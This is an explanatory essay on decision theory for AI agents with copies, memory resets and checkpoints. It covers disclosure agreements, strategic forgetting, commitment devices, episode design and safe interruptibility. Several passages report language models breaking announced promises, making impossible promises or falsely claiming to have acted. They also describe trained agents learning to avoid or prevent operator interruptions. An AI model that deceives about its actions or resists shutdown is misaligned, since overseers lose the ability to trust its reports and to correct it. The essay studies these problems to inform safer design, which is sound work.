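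An inventor selling an idea faces *Arrow's disclosure paradox*, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow. A buyer won't pay without seeing the idea, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes having AI agents inspect the idea and negotiate for both sides, then forget it if they don't reach a deal.

The agents run in a *trusted execution environment*, secure hardware that hides its data even from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives its agent the idea. The inventor's agent reveals the idea to the buyer's agent, and they bargain. If both accept a price, the program releases the idea to the buyer and the money to the inventor. If either refuses, or time runs out, the program deletes the whole session.

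Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the buyer's investment, but the inventor working alone could earn only $400,000 from it. Without the agreement, the inventor reveals nothing and earns $400,000. With it, the inventor can safely reveal everything, and the agents split the extra $600,000 equally. The buyer therefore pays $700,000 for something worth $1 million.

This works only if stealing the idea from the hardware doesn't pay. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among machines from different providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If *p* is the probability of detecting each provider's breach and *C* is the penalty, the secret is safe up to a value of

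*k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) ÷ (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With a detection probability of 1/2 and a penalty of $1 million, this is $1 million for one provider and $21 million for three. The figure for three assumes that breaches are detected independently. The formula above uses the probability of detecting at least one breach, but an earlier step in the paper uses *p*ᵏ, which would make a larger conspiracy harder to detect. If the invention is worth more, the inventor can reveal only part of it, which is still better for both sides than revealing nothing.

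The agents may also misjudge the price. A budget cap limits how much the buyer can overpay, and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low. In one of the paper's examples, where the most valuable invention is worth 1, the buyer still gains on average with pricing errors of up to 0.6 with a cap and up to 0.4 without one.

An agent also has to recognise when it is safe to talk. Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested this in *Security awareness in LLM agents* by having ten language models play the inventor's agent. Another model scored how much of the invention each one revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

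| What the prompt and tools indicated | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No secure environment | 0.303 |
| A claim that the environment was secure | 0.445 |
| The claim, and a proof that passed | 0.468 |
| The claim, and a proof that failed | 0.091 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed proof than with the claim alone. A successful proof led seven models to reveal more and three to reveal less. The agents therefore responded consistently to a warning, but often didn't use evidence that they were safe. Bottazzi and Park didn't use real secure hardware, and the "proof" was just a tool's output. A model that remained cautious was therefore right not to trust it, although it couldn't have known this. Some models may also have held back for reasons unrelated to security.

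### Choosing to forget

In *Conditional Recall*, Christoph Schlegel and Xinyuan Sun treat forgetting as a move in a game. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories but leaves the player aware of having taken it. Other players can also see that the player took it, so they can change their behaviour. Software could do something similar by deleting selected information inside secure hardware.

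In one example, which the paper credits to Wei Dai, a shop sells a product to the same customer on two days. The customer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and is the same on both days. If the shop remembers the first day, it charges 0.3 at first. A customer who buys reveals a high valuation and faces a price of 0.6 the next day, while one who doesn't buy sees 0.3 again. Knowing this, customers buy on the first day only if they value the product at 0.6 or more. The shop's expected revenue is

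0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

(The paper swaps the probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 in this calculation but gives the right total.) A shop that forgets the customer charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average. Forgetting works like a promise not to raise the price, but without any temptation to break it.

The customer's expected benefit falls from 0.325 to 0.25, a loss larger than the shop's gain. Forgetting can therefore help the agent that forgets while making the outcome worse overall.

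In the paper's bargaining example, too, the side that forgets has the advantage. A carpet seller asks for $10,000, the buyer offers $4,000, and each waits for the other to give in. If the buyer forgets how long they have been waiting, the seller can't wear him down by holding out longer. In one equilibrium, the seller then accepts $4,000.

Forgetting is useful in these cases only if the other side can be confident that it happened. A program could keep a hidden copy of what it claims to have deleted. Secure hardware makes this harder, but Schlegel and Sun note that attackers have extracted secrets from it by studying its timing and memory access patterns.

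Forgetting sometimes helps only if everyone does it. The paper describes a gang that extorts money from a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, so that later owners will be afraid. One owner gains nothing by forgetting the gang's past violence, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners forget and the gang knows it, killing no longer builds its reputation, so it accepts low offers. Similarly, erasing the memory of one run of an agent with several copies achieves little if another run, a shared log or an old checkpoint still contains the information.

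## Bind later runs to a plan

An agent's later runs may not follow its policy, even if the policy is the best one and the agent has all the memory it needs. Usually they have no reason to depart from it, because a policy specifies what to do for each thing the agent might learn. Piccione and Rubinstein cite a well-known result that with perfect recall, the plan that is best at the start stays best at every later decision. The result doesn't cover copies with separate interests, agents that forget, or agents whose choices someone else can predict.

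### Why a later run departs

Suppose an operator starts ten copies of a trading agent, each of which tries to make as much money as possible for its own account. A data licence costs $20 and would earn every copy $5. The operator plans to number the copies at random and have number 1 buy the licence. Before the numbering, each copy expects to gain $5 and has a 1/10 chance of paying $20, so the plan is worth $3 to each copy and $30 in total.

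The operator then tells each copy its number. Number 1 will lose $15 if it buys the licence and nothing if it refuses, so it refuses, and no copy earns anything. Number 1 still wants money for its own account, but it now knows that it is the one that has to pay. Refusing is the right choice under both evidential and causal decision theory, because no other copy faces this choice.

If the ten copies pooled their money, copy 1 would buy the licence, because the $50 benefit exceeds the $20 cost. An owner who wants runs to keep to a plan should therefore start by giving them a common goal.

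With separate accounts, a run may also depart from the plan because it takes the other runs' choices as fixed. Suppose ten copies are unnumbered, and each can buy a different licence that costs $20 and earns each of the ten copies $5. If they all buy, each gains $30. But whatever the other nine do, a copy that refuses saves $20 and gives up only $5. If every copy reasons this way, none earns anything. Evidential decision theory does help here, because each copy can expect identical copies to choose as it does.

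A run that shares the plan's goal may still depart from the plan if it weighs the possible worlds differently. In the two-cluster example, if the operator settles every ticket, the best plan is to refuse tickets on cluster A at 50 cents, but a run that takes the halfer view and reasons causally will buy them. Similarly, the absent-minded driver is tempted to re-plan because he weighs the possible trips differently once he reaches an exit.

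New information can tempt even a single agent that remembers everything. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a betting example from Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

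The best plan is to bet on the Yankees every time, for an expected gain of $7. But an evidential reasoner prefers the Red Sox whatever the predictor says. If it says you will win, the Red Sox pay $2 and the Yankees only $1. If it says you will lose, you lose $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees. The evidential reasoner therefore always bets on the Red Sox, for an expected loss of $7. A causal reasoner ignores the prediction, because it has no effect on the game, and keeps betting on the Yankees.

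### When later runs don't know about a departure

A run that departs from a plan may be unable to tell later runs that it did. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, uses this point to criticise Piccione and Rubinstein's test of time consistency, which lets a run revise the plan for all later decisions.

His example fits a job with two runs. The first run sees whether a file is of type X or type Y, which are equally likely. It can stop and earn $2, or pass the file to a second run, which doesn't know the type and must choose between two tools. The left tool earns $5 on type X, the right tool earns $6 on type Y, and each earns nothing on the other type. The best plan is to stop on X, and to pass the file on and use the right tool on Y, which earns $4 on average.

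When the first run sees type X, continuing would earn $5 if the second run then used the left tool. But the second run sees nothing unusual, so it assumes that the first run followed the plan, uses the right tool and earns nothing. The first run therefore does better to stop.

Battigalli proposes that a run reviewing a plan should expect the plan to guide every later decision it could lead to. Every ex ante optimal plan passes this test, but so do some worse plans. For example, the plan to continue on X, stop on Y and use the left tool passes even though it earns only $3.50, because neither run can improve on it alone. If the first run could leave a one-word note about the file's type, it would be worth continuing with both types, and the average would rise to $5.50. A designer should look for a way to pass on this information before trying to bind the runs to the $4 plan.

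### Sophisticated, resolute and updateless choice

An agent that makes a *sophisticated choice* predicts where its later runs will depart from a plan and takes this into account when choosing. Piccione and Rubinstein trace this approach to Robert Strotz, who in 1956 modelled a person as a series of selves, each unable to control the later ones. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. She therefore stays at home, even though going and not drinking would be best.

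In the licence example, a sophisticated agent knows that copy number 1 will refuse to pay. The agent can collect $2 from every copy before the numbering, which covers the cost and leaves each copy with a guaranteed gain of $3. If it can't collect the money in time, it has to give up the licence.

An agent that makes a *resolute choice* carries out a plan because it adopted that plan. Meacham says Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman have proposed rules of this type. A resolute copy number 1 pays the $20 if the copies settled on the plan before they were numbered.

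With *updateless choice*, an agent always acts on the policy that was best at the start, whether or not anyone made a plan. Meacham's version is *cohesive decision theory*. It gives each policy the value

sum over worlds *w* of (initial credence in *w* under the policy) × (initial value of *w*).

The agent then does whatever the highest-valued policy prescribes for its present situation. It still responds to what it learns, because a policy can prescribe different actions in different situations. But it doesn't use its new credences to choose a different policy.

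Resolute and updateless agents can act differently if a run starts in the middle of a problem. Suppose an agent faces two transparent boxes, one of which always contains $1,000. A predictor puts $1 million in the other if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take both. Someone could set this up for a software agent by simulating it from its checkpoint before starting the run. Once the run can see the money, under either causal or evidential decision theory, it should take both boxes. An almost perfect predictor will have foreseen this, so the run usually finds only $1,000.

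A run that starts in front of the boxes has made no plan, so it has nothing to carry out under resolute choice. Under the evidential version of Meacham's theory, it should take one box whatever it sees, and a run that follows this theory usually finds $1 million.

Some critics ask why an agent should act on its initial credences when it has better ones. Meacham replies that this objection assumes the standard theory of what is reasonable, which is in dispute. This seems a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it won't persuade a number 1 that cares only about its own account and knows it will lose $15.

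It is also unclear which credences count as initial. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first ones an agent had, and prefers those it ought to have with no evidence. For software, the checkpoint may already contain the information that causes the problem, even though it looks like a natural starting point. If an operator numbers the copies and then saves each one, copy 1, reasoning from its own checkpoint, has always known its number, so it refuses to pay. A designer who wants updateless runs therefore has to specify the starting point separately from the checkpoint.

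### Whether the inability to bind is an excuse

*Binding* oneself means committing irrevocably to a future course of action. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) argues that a perfectly rational agent can do badly merely because it can't bind itself.

In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, so that he finishes within an hour. Eve likes apple, but she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, and expulsion is worth −10. Whatever she does with the others, taking each piece gives her more apple and can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9, when refusing them all would have given her 0.

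If Eve can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. Just intending to stop there doesn't help, because she will still gain by taking the next piece. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that she suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

They also describe a version that resembles parallel copies with shared funds. A separate advisor decides about each piece. The advisors all want what is best for Eve, and they decide at the same time in separate cubicles. Advisor 37 can't influence the others, so he recommends taking piece 37, and every other advisor reasons the same way. An evidential reasoner could refuse the piece because refusing would be a sign that similar advisors are refusing too. The three authors reject this reasoning because they are causal decision theorists.

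*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* examines binding as one of several possible solutions to problems of this kind. It compares Eve to someone with circular preferences, since a series of trades can exploit her even though her preferences have no obvious defect.

Meacham objects to the general principle behind the defence of Eve, which is that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. He argues that adding binding options creates a different problem, so a theory that does well there can still be faulted for doing badly in the original. The defence would work if every theory led unbound agents to disaster, but cohesive decision theory allows Eve to stop after finitely many pieces.

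He also distinguishes binding that gives an agent extra options, such as locking in a plan now, from binding that gives it the willpower to follow through later. Only the extra options help an agent that follows standard decision theory, because it would never use willpower to do something the theory forbids at the time.

Eve's case depends on there being infinitely many pieces. If the limit were a million pieces, she would have good reason to refuse the piece that took her over it. A designer is more likely to meet a case like that of the ten copies that can each buy a licence, where each copy gains by refusing even though the number of copies is finite. In that case, the designer can change the decision theory, as Meacham's argument suggests, or provide a way to bind the copies.

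Binding has to be reliable when many runs depend on it. Arntzenius and his co-authors note that if Eve had an independent one in ten million chance of slipping and taking each piece, she would be certain to take infinitely many. If a lock has an independent 1% chance of failing in each run, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs. This is serious if a single departure can ruin the plan, for instance by emptying a shared purse.

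### Commitment devices

An owner who can't rely on the runs to keep to a plan can use something outside them.

| Device | What a later run must verify | If the plan rested on a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Someone else holds the money and can tell whether the run departed | The run can depart by giving up the deposit |
| Locked code | The locked version is the one now running | The lock carries out the mistake until someone removes it |
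| Signed instructions | Who signed them, and that they are still in force | The run may notice the mistake but needs someone to release it |
| Coordinator | The approval is genuine and covers this bet | Every run repeats the mistake, but one correction fixes them all |

In the licence example, every copy could deposit $16 before the numbering. If number 1 refuses to buy the licence, the other nine share its deposit. Number 1 would lose $15 by buying and $16 by refusing, so it buys. Now suppose the plan was mistaken and the licence will earn each copy only $1. Buying would lose number 1 $19, so it gives up the deposit, and the group avoids paying $20 for something worth $10. With a $25 deposit, number 1 would still have bought the licence. Deposits also tie up money, here $160, and they don't deter runs that share an account if the forfeited money goes back into it.

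Locked code can buy the licence without asking number 1. The other copies then need to check that the running program is the locked one, which they can do by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of its code. Locking a language model's parameters is a weaker commitment, because the model's behaviour can still change with its instructions.

A lock stops a run from correcting a mistake that it discovers in the plan. If there is a 20% chance that the licence earns each copy only $1, an unconditional lock is worth 0.8 × $30 − 0.2 × $10, or $22, to the group. A lock that first checks the licence reliably and buys it only if it is good is worth $24, minus the cost of the check. The check should use evidence that number 1 can't invent, since number 1 gains by claiming that the licence is worthless.

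Signed instructions let an earlier run or the operator tell later runs what to do. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a message and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the instruction is wise or up to date. The operator should keep the key outside the checkpoint, because otherwise every copy can sign new instructions, including a copy that would abandon the plan.

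The run also needs a record of whether an instruction still applies. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) proposes storing one outside the model, with a trigger, an action and a status of pending, done or cancelled. Without the status, a run restored from an old checkpoint might carry out an instruction again. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can also fail to act even when it recognises that it is time to.

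A coordinator can enforce the plan by approving or rejecting each bet. In the two-cluster example, it would reject tickets on A at 50 cents, whatever the run's credence in A. But it needs accurate information about the runs. If it assumes cluster B has 10 runs when there are actually 20, it will approve tickets at 25 cents, expecting an average profit of 10 cents per job. The owner will lose an average of 40 cents per job.

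### Whether language models keep commitments

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether language models keep promises or carry out delayed tasks. None restored an agent from a checkpoint and asked it to honour an earlier run's promise, but some came close.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games, played in groups of three to five. The experimenters assigned each player a public announcement of what it would do, and the model then chose its action privately. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, and most did so without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The rules made announcements free and non-binding, so the result shows how models behave without a commitment device, not that they would disobey an instruction to keep a promise.

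In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models chose their own announcements. Five agents played each game for ten rounds, and in every round they wrote a private plan, made an announcement and then acted. When all five agents used the same model, the share of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6%, depending on the model and the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. It broke 61.9% of its announcements in a game where someone had to volunteer to give up some reward for everyone's benefit, a situation much like number 1's in the licence example.

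In the conditions where models broke their announcements most often, their private plans had already described the departure more than 90% of the time. Breaking an announcement didn't always hurt the group. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama 4 Maverick usually announced an expensive meal and ordered a cheap one, which left all five agents better off than if they had ordered expensive meals. In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted all ten rounds. An operator who restarts a job with a different model therefore can't assume that the new model will treat inherited promises the same way.

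An agent may also fail to keep a commitment because it forgets or misses the moment to act. In *PM-Bench*, Liu and Gabriel (2026) had eight models carry out delayed tasks alongside other activities during a simulated week. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, scored 65.1% on a measure that penalises both missed tasks and actions at the wrong time. Passing on an earlier state may make decisions more stable. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this lowered its measure of instability by 82% across 12 newer models. But the paper also suggests that training models to give improved answers may encourage them to revise earlier conclusions they were supposed to keep.

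A chatbot may promise to remind you tomorrow even though no later run can keep the promise, because nothing will start it again until you write. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar follow-ups. Without tools or any description of how they would run, four smaller open-weight models made an impossible promise or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of their responses. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, though it judged its own replies. Telling the smaller models that they couldn't act later cut their failures by nearly half when they had no tools. When they had a scheduler, describing it didn't make them use it more reliably. An operator can check for empty promises by requiring each promise to come with a call to the scheduler, memory or ticket system that will make it happen.

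*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of an inherited commitment. In 1,440 scripted workplace chats, a team member asks an assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. The experimenters wrote the assistant's promise into the chat in advance, so the model had to deal with a promise it hadn't written. In most versions, someone later tries to cancel the request. The condition comes true either soon afterwards or after 20 more steps. The table shows results without a policy on who may cancel.

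| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Acted after the requester cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 39% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 0% |

Some of the dropped promises came from one task whose request omitted the text to be posted, so several models asked for it instead of acting. The two models that always dropped a promise when the requester cancelled it also did so too often when somebody else told them to. When a colleague with no authority over the promise directly told them to drop it, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%.

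A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise largely corrected this in both models, but it made gpt-6-luna more likely to carry out promises that the requester or a named delegate had cancelled. Wei and colleagues then had the agents keep a ledger of their commitments. The ledger stopped four of the five models tested from acting on cancelled promises. gpt-6-luna handled 49% of cases correctly with the policy alone and 83% with both the policy and the ledger.

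## Set where an episode begins and ends

How an agent treats its later runs also depends on how its designers trained it. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Designers usually divide its activity into *episodes*, such as one game, one job or one day of work. Ending an episode involves three separate choices: what the agent forgets, what the designer resets in the world, and over what period the designer adds up the reward.

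### Three choices in one boundary

In a computer game, the board, the agent's memory and the score usually all reset together. These resets can happen at different times when an agent does real work. For instance, an operator might restore a support agent from the same checkpoint every morning but leave the ticket queue as it was at the end of the previous day's run.

Suppose that tidying the queue costs this agent 1 point today and earns it 3 points tomorrow.

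| Memory | World | Span of reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset daily | Reset daily | One day | Tidying costs 1 point and helps nobody |
| Reset daily | Carries over | One day | Tidying gains 2 points overall, but the reward includes only the cost |
| Reset daily | Carries over | One week | The reward includes the gain, though no run remembers tidying |
| Kept | Reset daily | One day | The agent can repeat the same day with the benefit of experience |

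The last combination can spoil a test. Suppose an agent guesses the answer to a question with four options, sees whether it was right, and then gets the same question again. If it remembers its earlier guesses, its chance of being right rises from 25% on the first attempt to 100% on the fourth, even though it has learned only the answer to that question.

The absent-minded driver's memory resets between the exits, but his position on the road carries over and one payoff covers the whole trip. Suppose a designer instead treated each exit as an episode with its own reward. At the first exit, the reward would be 0 whether he left or continued. At the second, it would be 4 for leaving and 1 for continuing. The driver would therefore learn to leave at every exit, so he would always take the first one and get 0 per trip, while the best policy averages 4/3.

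### How training sets the credence a system reports

Suppose designers train a system to report, when a run starts, the probability that its job is on cluster A. A common penalty is *logarithmic loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the truth. Let *q* be the reported probability of A. If the designers add up the loss over all runs, the expected loss per job is

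−0.8 ln *q* − 2 ln(1 − *q*),

because a job on A has one run and a job on B has ten. The slope is zero when 0.8/*q* = 2/(1 − *q*), so the best report is 0.8/2.8, or 0.286. If they first average the loss within each job, the 2 becomes 0.2 and the best report is 0.8.

| Reported probability of A | Loss over 1,000 jobs, summed over runs | Loss over 1,000 jobs, averaged within each job |
|---|---|---|
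| 0.286 | 1,675 | 1,070 |
| 0.800 | 3,397 | 500 |

One line of a training script can therefore decide between thirding and halving, even if nobody on the team has heard of either.

Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, found the same split for Sleeping Beauty with squared error. They consider both answers reasonable, since she might care about all her opinions or only about the one she has now. If a coin toss instead determines whether God creates a duplicate of her, they favour 1/2, because she needn't care about another person's errors. *Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom* disagrees about the original case and argues that halving does worse than thirding even on average accuracy. This dispute over which credence is rational doesn't change what a given loss will train a system to report.

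Any *strictly proper* penalty gives the same two answers. A penalty is strictly proper if a forecaster can minimise it on average only by reporting the true probability. *Sleeping beauty an accuracy based approach* proves this and also examines a third method, which pools all the wakings from several experiments and averages the penalty across them. Under this method, the best credence in heads is 1/2 with one experiment and 5/12 with two, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of experiments grows.

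Machine learning systems often work this way because they process data in batches and average the loss over each batch. In the two-cluster example, if each batch contains all the runs from a certain number of jobs, the best report depends on that number.

| Jobs per batch | Best report for A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.29 |

An engineer who changes the batch size to suit the hardware could therefore change the credence the system reports. Drawing individual runs at random from a large pool avoids this, because the best report is then 0.286 for any batch size.

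Averaging loss within each job also changes the best report if some runs know their position. If the first run of each job sees that it is the first, its loss on B counts for only a tenth of the job's average, so its best report for A is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.02), or 0.98. Lewis's form of halving gives the same answer, which exposes the system to Draper and Pust's Dutch book. With summed loss, the best report is 0.80. To get double halving, the designers would have to average only over runs in the job that saw the same input.

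The right weighting depends on what the report is for. If another program uses it to buy tickets one run at a time, and the operator settles all of them, the designers should sum the loss, because causal thirding maximises the expected payout whenever payoffs add up (*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, 2017). If the report goes to a manager who wants to know what share of jobs run on A, averaging within jobs gives the right figure. Anyone who knows the number of runs can convert either figure into the other. For example, odds of 4 to 1 per job become 4 to 10 per run.

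People who train language models by reinforcement learning face a related problem when answers differ in length, because they must decide whether to count each answer or each word equally. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) mentions two 2025 methods, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, that address such length biases.

### When actions pay off in the next episode

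An agent whose reward covers only one episode may still prepare for the next if the world carries over between them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this depends on the training method. Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't see.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
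|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 1/2 but lowers the next step's by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. The experimenters set the learning algorithm to maximize only the current step's reward, so the algorithm passed the test if the agent learned to defect. Despite its name, cooperation here stands for behaviour a designer may not want, such as a news recommender changing its readers' interests to make them easier to predict.

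An ordinary learning algorithm almost always passed. The experimenters then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents trained this way often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner still considered only the current step, but those that happened to cooperate had better results at selection, so more copies of them survived.

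Some agents cooperated even when selection took place after every step, so a longer time span can't explain their cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the selection process also picks up a correlation. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation tends to appear alongside high rewards. An evidential decision theorist might reason similarly about identical runs, but here the pattern comes from the data without any reasoning by the agent.

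To test this explanation, they used *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and did not select between learners. This agent also considered only the current reward. In three of five experiments, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. It mostly repeated its previous action, so its estimates for defecting and cooperating stayed close together.

A remedy called *context swapping* moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so another learner benefits from its cooperation. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. Swapping didn't work well in a simulated news service, where the recommender's choices changed both the readers' interests and who kept using the service. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner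 there, but it also changed the readers faster.

These were very small systems, and the policy in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number. The results show that a short reward span doesn't always remove an incentive, but not how often current agents respond to one. They are still relevant to the common practice of choosing among saved versions of an agent. Suppose a team trains an agent on one-day rewards, saves 20 versions, and deploys the one with the best average over a month. That choice favours behaviour that improves results on later days, even though the daily rewards didn't. Context swapping wouldn't help if the team ran copies of one version in all the environments, because that version would still get the benefit.

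*MONA* (2025), a more recent safety proposal, also uses *myopic* training, which counts only the immediate reward, to stop an agent from learning strategies that exploit a faulty reward over several steps. The reward for each action includes an overseer's judgement of whether the action is a good idea in the long run, so the agent can still act with the future in mind. The 2020 experiments suggest that anyone using such a method should check how the whole process selects between agents, as well as the reward for each step.

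### Why a time-out is not an ending

Many learning methods estimate the *value* of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the method moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Using the next state's estimate is called *bootstrapping*. At a true ending nothing follows, so the method uses only the reward.

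Problems arise if the operator stops a run for convenience and the training program treats this as a true ending. Suppose a job pays 1 per step indefinitely, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Its value is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. During training, the operator cuts off the run with probability 10% after each step. If the program records each cut-off as an ending, the estimate *v* settles where

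*v* = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × *v*,

which gives 5.26. An agent with this estimate would accept a single payment of 6 to end the job for good, although continuing is worth 10.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two kinds of time limit. If the task ends at the limit, the agent should know how much time is left, because the same state is worth less near the end. If the limit exists only to give the agent varied experience in training, the program should keep bootstrapping when time runs out.

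One experiment uses a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move costs 1, and an episode lasts at most three steps. An agent that neither knows the remaining time nor is trained with bootstrapping at time-outs heads for the nearest goal even when it can't get there in time. An agent that knows the remaining time moves only if it can reach a goal before the episode ends, and otherwise stays where it is. An agent trained with bootstrapping at time-outs learns to head for the more valuable goal, which is the best policy if the task itself has no time limit.

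In another test, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours, when its program bootstrapped at time-outs. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the same correction raised total reward by about 10% to 20% on two walking tasks. According to *Learning to Locomote* (2020), researchers often overlook how they handle time limits or don't document it, although it affects the policy an agent learns.

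Telling an agent when its episode ends can create a different problem if the next episode starts where the last one ended. The hopping robot, when it knew the remaining time, learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little distance. In a simpler example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but jumping lands it in a trap where it loses 1 on every later step. Its best plan is to jump on the last step. This does no harm if the operator then resets the world, but if the next episode starts in the trap and lasts ten steps, the operator gains 1 from the first episode and loses 10 on the second. An operator who doesn't reset the world should therefore make each episode's reward account for the state in which the agent leaves the world.

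### Learning from interrupted runs

An operator may also stop an agent because it is about to do something harmful. If the agent learns that certain actions lead to interruptions, it may avoid those actions or try to prevent the interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains on half its trips, and a person then has to shut it down and carry it in. The average reward for a trip is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner would rather have it fetch boxes.

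Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, in the long run, it learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. Whether an agent learns this can depend on a small difference between learning rules. Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available in the next state, whichever action the agent then takes. *Sarsa*, a similar rule, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

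In a numerical example from the paper, each step counts half as much as the one before. A cautious option pays 0.9 per step and is worth 1.8 in total. A better option pays 1 per step and is worth 2, but the operator interrupts its second step at least half the time, and an interrupted step pays nothing. Even with no later interruptions, that option then yields at most

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.75.

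Sarsa learns this lower value and chooses the cautious option, while Q-learning still values the better option at 2. Safe-Sarsa, a variant of Sarsa, also gets the right answer because it updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action.

This result requires an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The probability that a stop command takes effect must therefore start below 1 and rise slowly towards it, which is awkward for an emergency stop. The proof also treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as something the environment does to it. If the warehouse robot's log records that it tried to carry a box and earned nothing, Q-learning will lower its estimate of the value of carrying boxes. The log should instead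 record the shutdown as a separate action that the operator imposed.

Deleting interrupted runs from the training data can make a bad method look good. Suppose a method succeeds half the time and earns 1, and fails half the time and loses 2. If a person stops every run that is about to fail and the designer deletes those runs, the method appears to earn 1 on average, when without supervision it would lose 0.5.

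Orseau and Armstrong extend their result, in a weaker form, to an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. This gap matters because developers commonly use such methods to train language models. Scheduled interruptions are also an open problem. An agent that expects to stop at 2 a.m. every night should save its work first, so it shouldn't act as if the interruption will never come.

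### Agents that simulate their own game

An episode can also pass information to the next one even when only the last episode counts for reward. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies two agents that watch a simulation of their own interaction before they act. Suppose they play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other agent gets 0.

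A single simulation doesn't help the agents cooperate. Agents that have seen it know they are in the real game and that nobody will react to what they do, so they defect. But the simulated agents could also watch a simulation first, and so on, with the device running another simulation with probability *p* each time and otherwise telling the agents to act immediately. Any pair of agents may then be simulated, in which case the pair one level up will see what they do.

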